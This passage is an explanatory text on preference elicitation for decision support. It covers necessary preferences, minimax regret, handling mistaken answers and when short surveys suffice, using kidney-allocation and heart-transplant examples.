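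If the participant can answer one more question, the researcher should ask them to choose between A and C, who tie when w is 0.5. If they pick A, w is between 0.5 and 0.7, and A is necessarily preferred to everyone else. If they pick C, w is between 0.35 and 0.5, and C is necessarily preferred to everyone else. Either answer settles the decision, even though the researcher still doesn't know w exactly.

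The heart-transplant results can be read in the same way. The optimised policy is better than the current one on five outcomes and worse only on travel distance. On the study's scales, everyone who gives life years at least 0.37 times as much weight as distance prefers the optimised policy, whatever their other weights. The average weights count life years about nine times as much as distance, so this ratio would have to be 25 times too high to reverse the recommendation. If the simulated outcomes are right, we can therefore be much more confident in the recommendation to replace the current policy than in the weights themselves. The choice between the optimised and greedy policies depends on the weights, because someone who cares only about life years prefers the greedy one.

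A necessary preference is only as reliable as the assumed model class. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) reports a complete necessary ranking of European countries when the value of each attribute is restricted to a straight line. More flexible curves can leave part of the order undetermined, so a complete ranking may depend as much on the assumption of linearity as on the answers.

### Minimising the largest regret

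Sometimes nobody can ask another question. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, recommend minimax regret, which limits the worst-case loss. The largest regret of an option x is

max over u and y of [u(y) − u(x)],

where u is any utility function in the consistent set and y is any available option. The rule picks the x for which this number is smallest.

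In the kidney example, A has a maximum regret of 0.21, because C would be better by that much if w were 0.35. B has a maximum regret of 0.15, so minimax regret selects B. A researcher who set w to the midpoint of its range, 0.525, would have picked A.

Minimax regret picks B, even though no value of w makes B the best patient, because choosing B limits the size of the worst possible mistake. The choice also depends on patients who don't get the kidney. If C leaves the waiting list, A's largest regret falls to 0.095, and the recommendation switches from B to A. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that the rule violates the principle that irrelevant alternatives shouldn't matter, and that many people consider it too cautious.

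One reason to judge results by the worst-case loss is that the alternative is to assign a probability to every possible utility function and maximise expected utility, and those probabilities are hard to justify. A good average also does not help a person who gets a bad decision. In procurement, some clients wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they could lose if they stopped answering questions.

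The guarantee no longer holds if an answer is wrong. Suppose the participant's true w is 0.6, but they mistakenly pick C on the last question. The consistent set now runs from 0.35 to 0.5, C appears necessarily best, and the participant loses 0.14 without any warning. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that counts how many answers each candidate set of weights contradicts. The method keeps every candidate whose count is within a chosen margin of the lowest, and recommends an option only when it is best for all of them. This takes more questions but allows for occasional mistakes.

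### When a short survey is enough

The kidney example needed only three answers because the researcher wanted to make a decision, not measure w. Boutilier and colleagues make the same point about larger problems, where finding a nearly optimal decision often takes only a fraction of the information needed to find the best one. Answering further questions may take the person more effort than the improvement in the decision justifies.

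Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, estimate how much effort this can save. Their method uses ratios, as Sempere's app does, and assumes the same kind of random error as Moss's regression. After each answer, it ranks the options again, and the person then compares the top-ranked option with the highest-ranked one it hasn't yet been compared with. The method stops once the calculated chance of losing more than 5% of the best option's value is at most 10%.

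In simulations, this rule cut the number of questions asked after an initial set by 11–36%. When the rule ended the session, the loss was above 5% in at most 9.5% of runs. But the calculation depends on assumptions about the size of people's errors, and a few wild answers like Leech's could make it misleading. The method also gives only a rough picture of the weaker options, so it is suited to finding a winner but not to learning what people value.

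Another argument for short surveys, that people answer carelessly when long ones tire them, has weaker support than one might expect. The experiments in *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* gave online participants up to 30 choices between options with several attributes, and careless answering increased detectably, but only a little.

The 22 people who dropped out of the heart-transplant study answered 8.3 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 11.2. Because the number of questions can't be negative, a standard deviation this large implies that most left very early and a few stayed much longer. Many were probably put off by the task itself rather than its length. Thirty questions therefore seem reasonable for most people, but these experiments don't show how carefully anyone would answer a sixtieth question.
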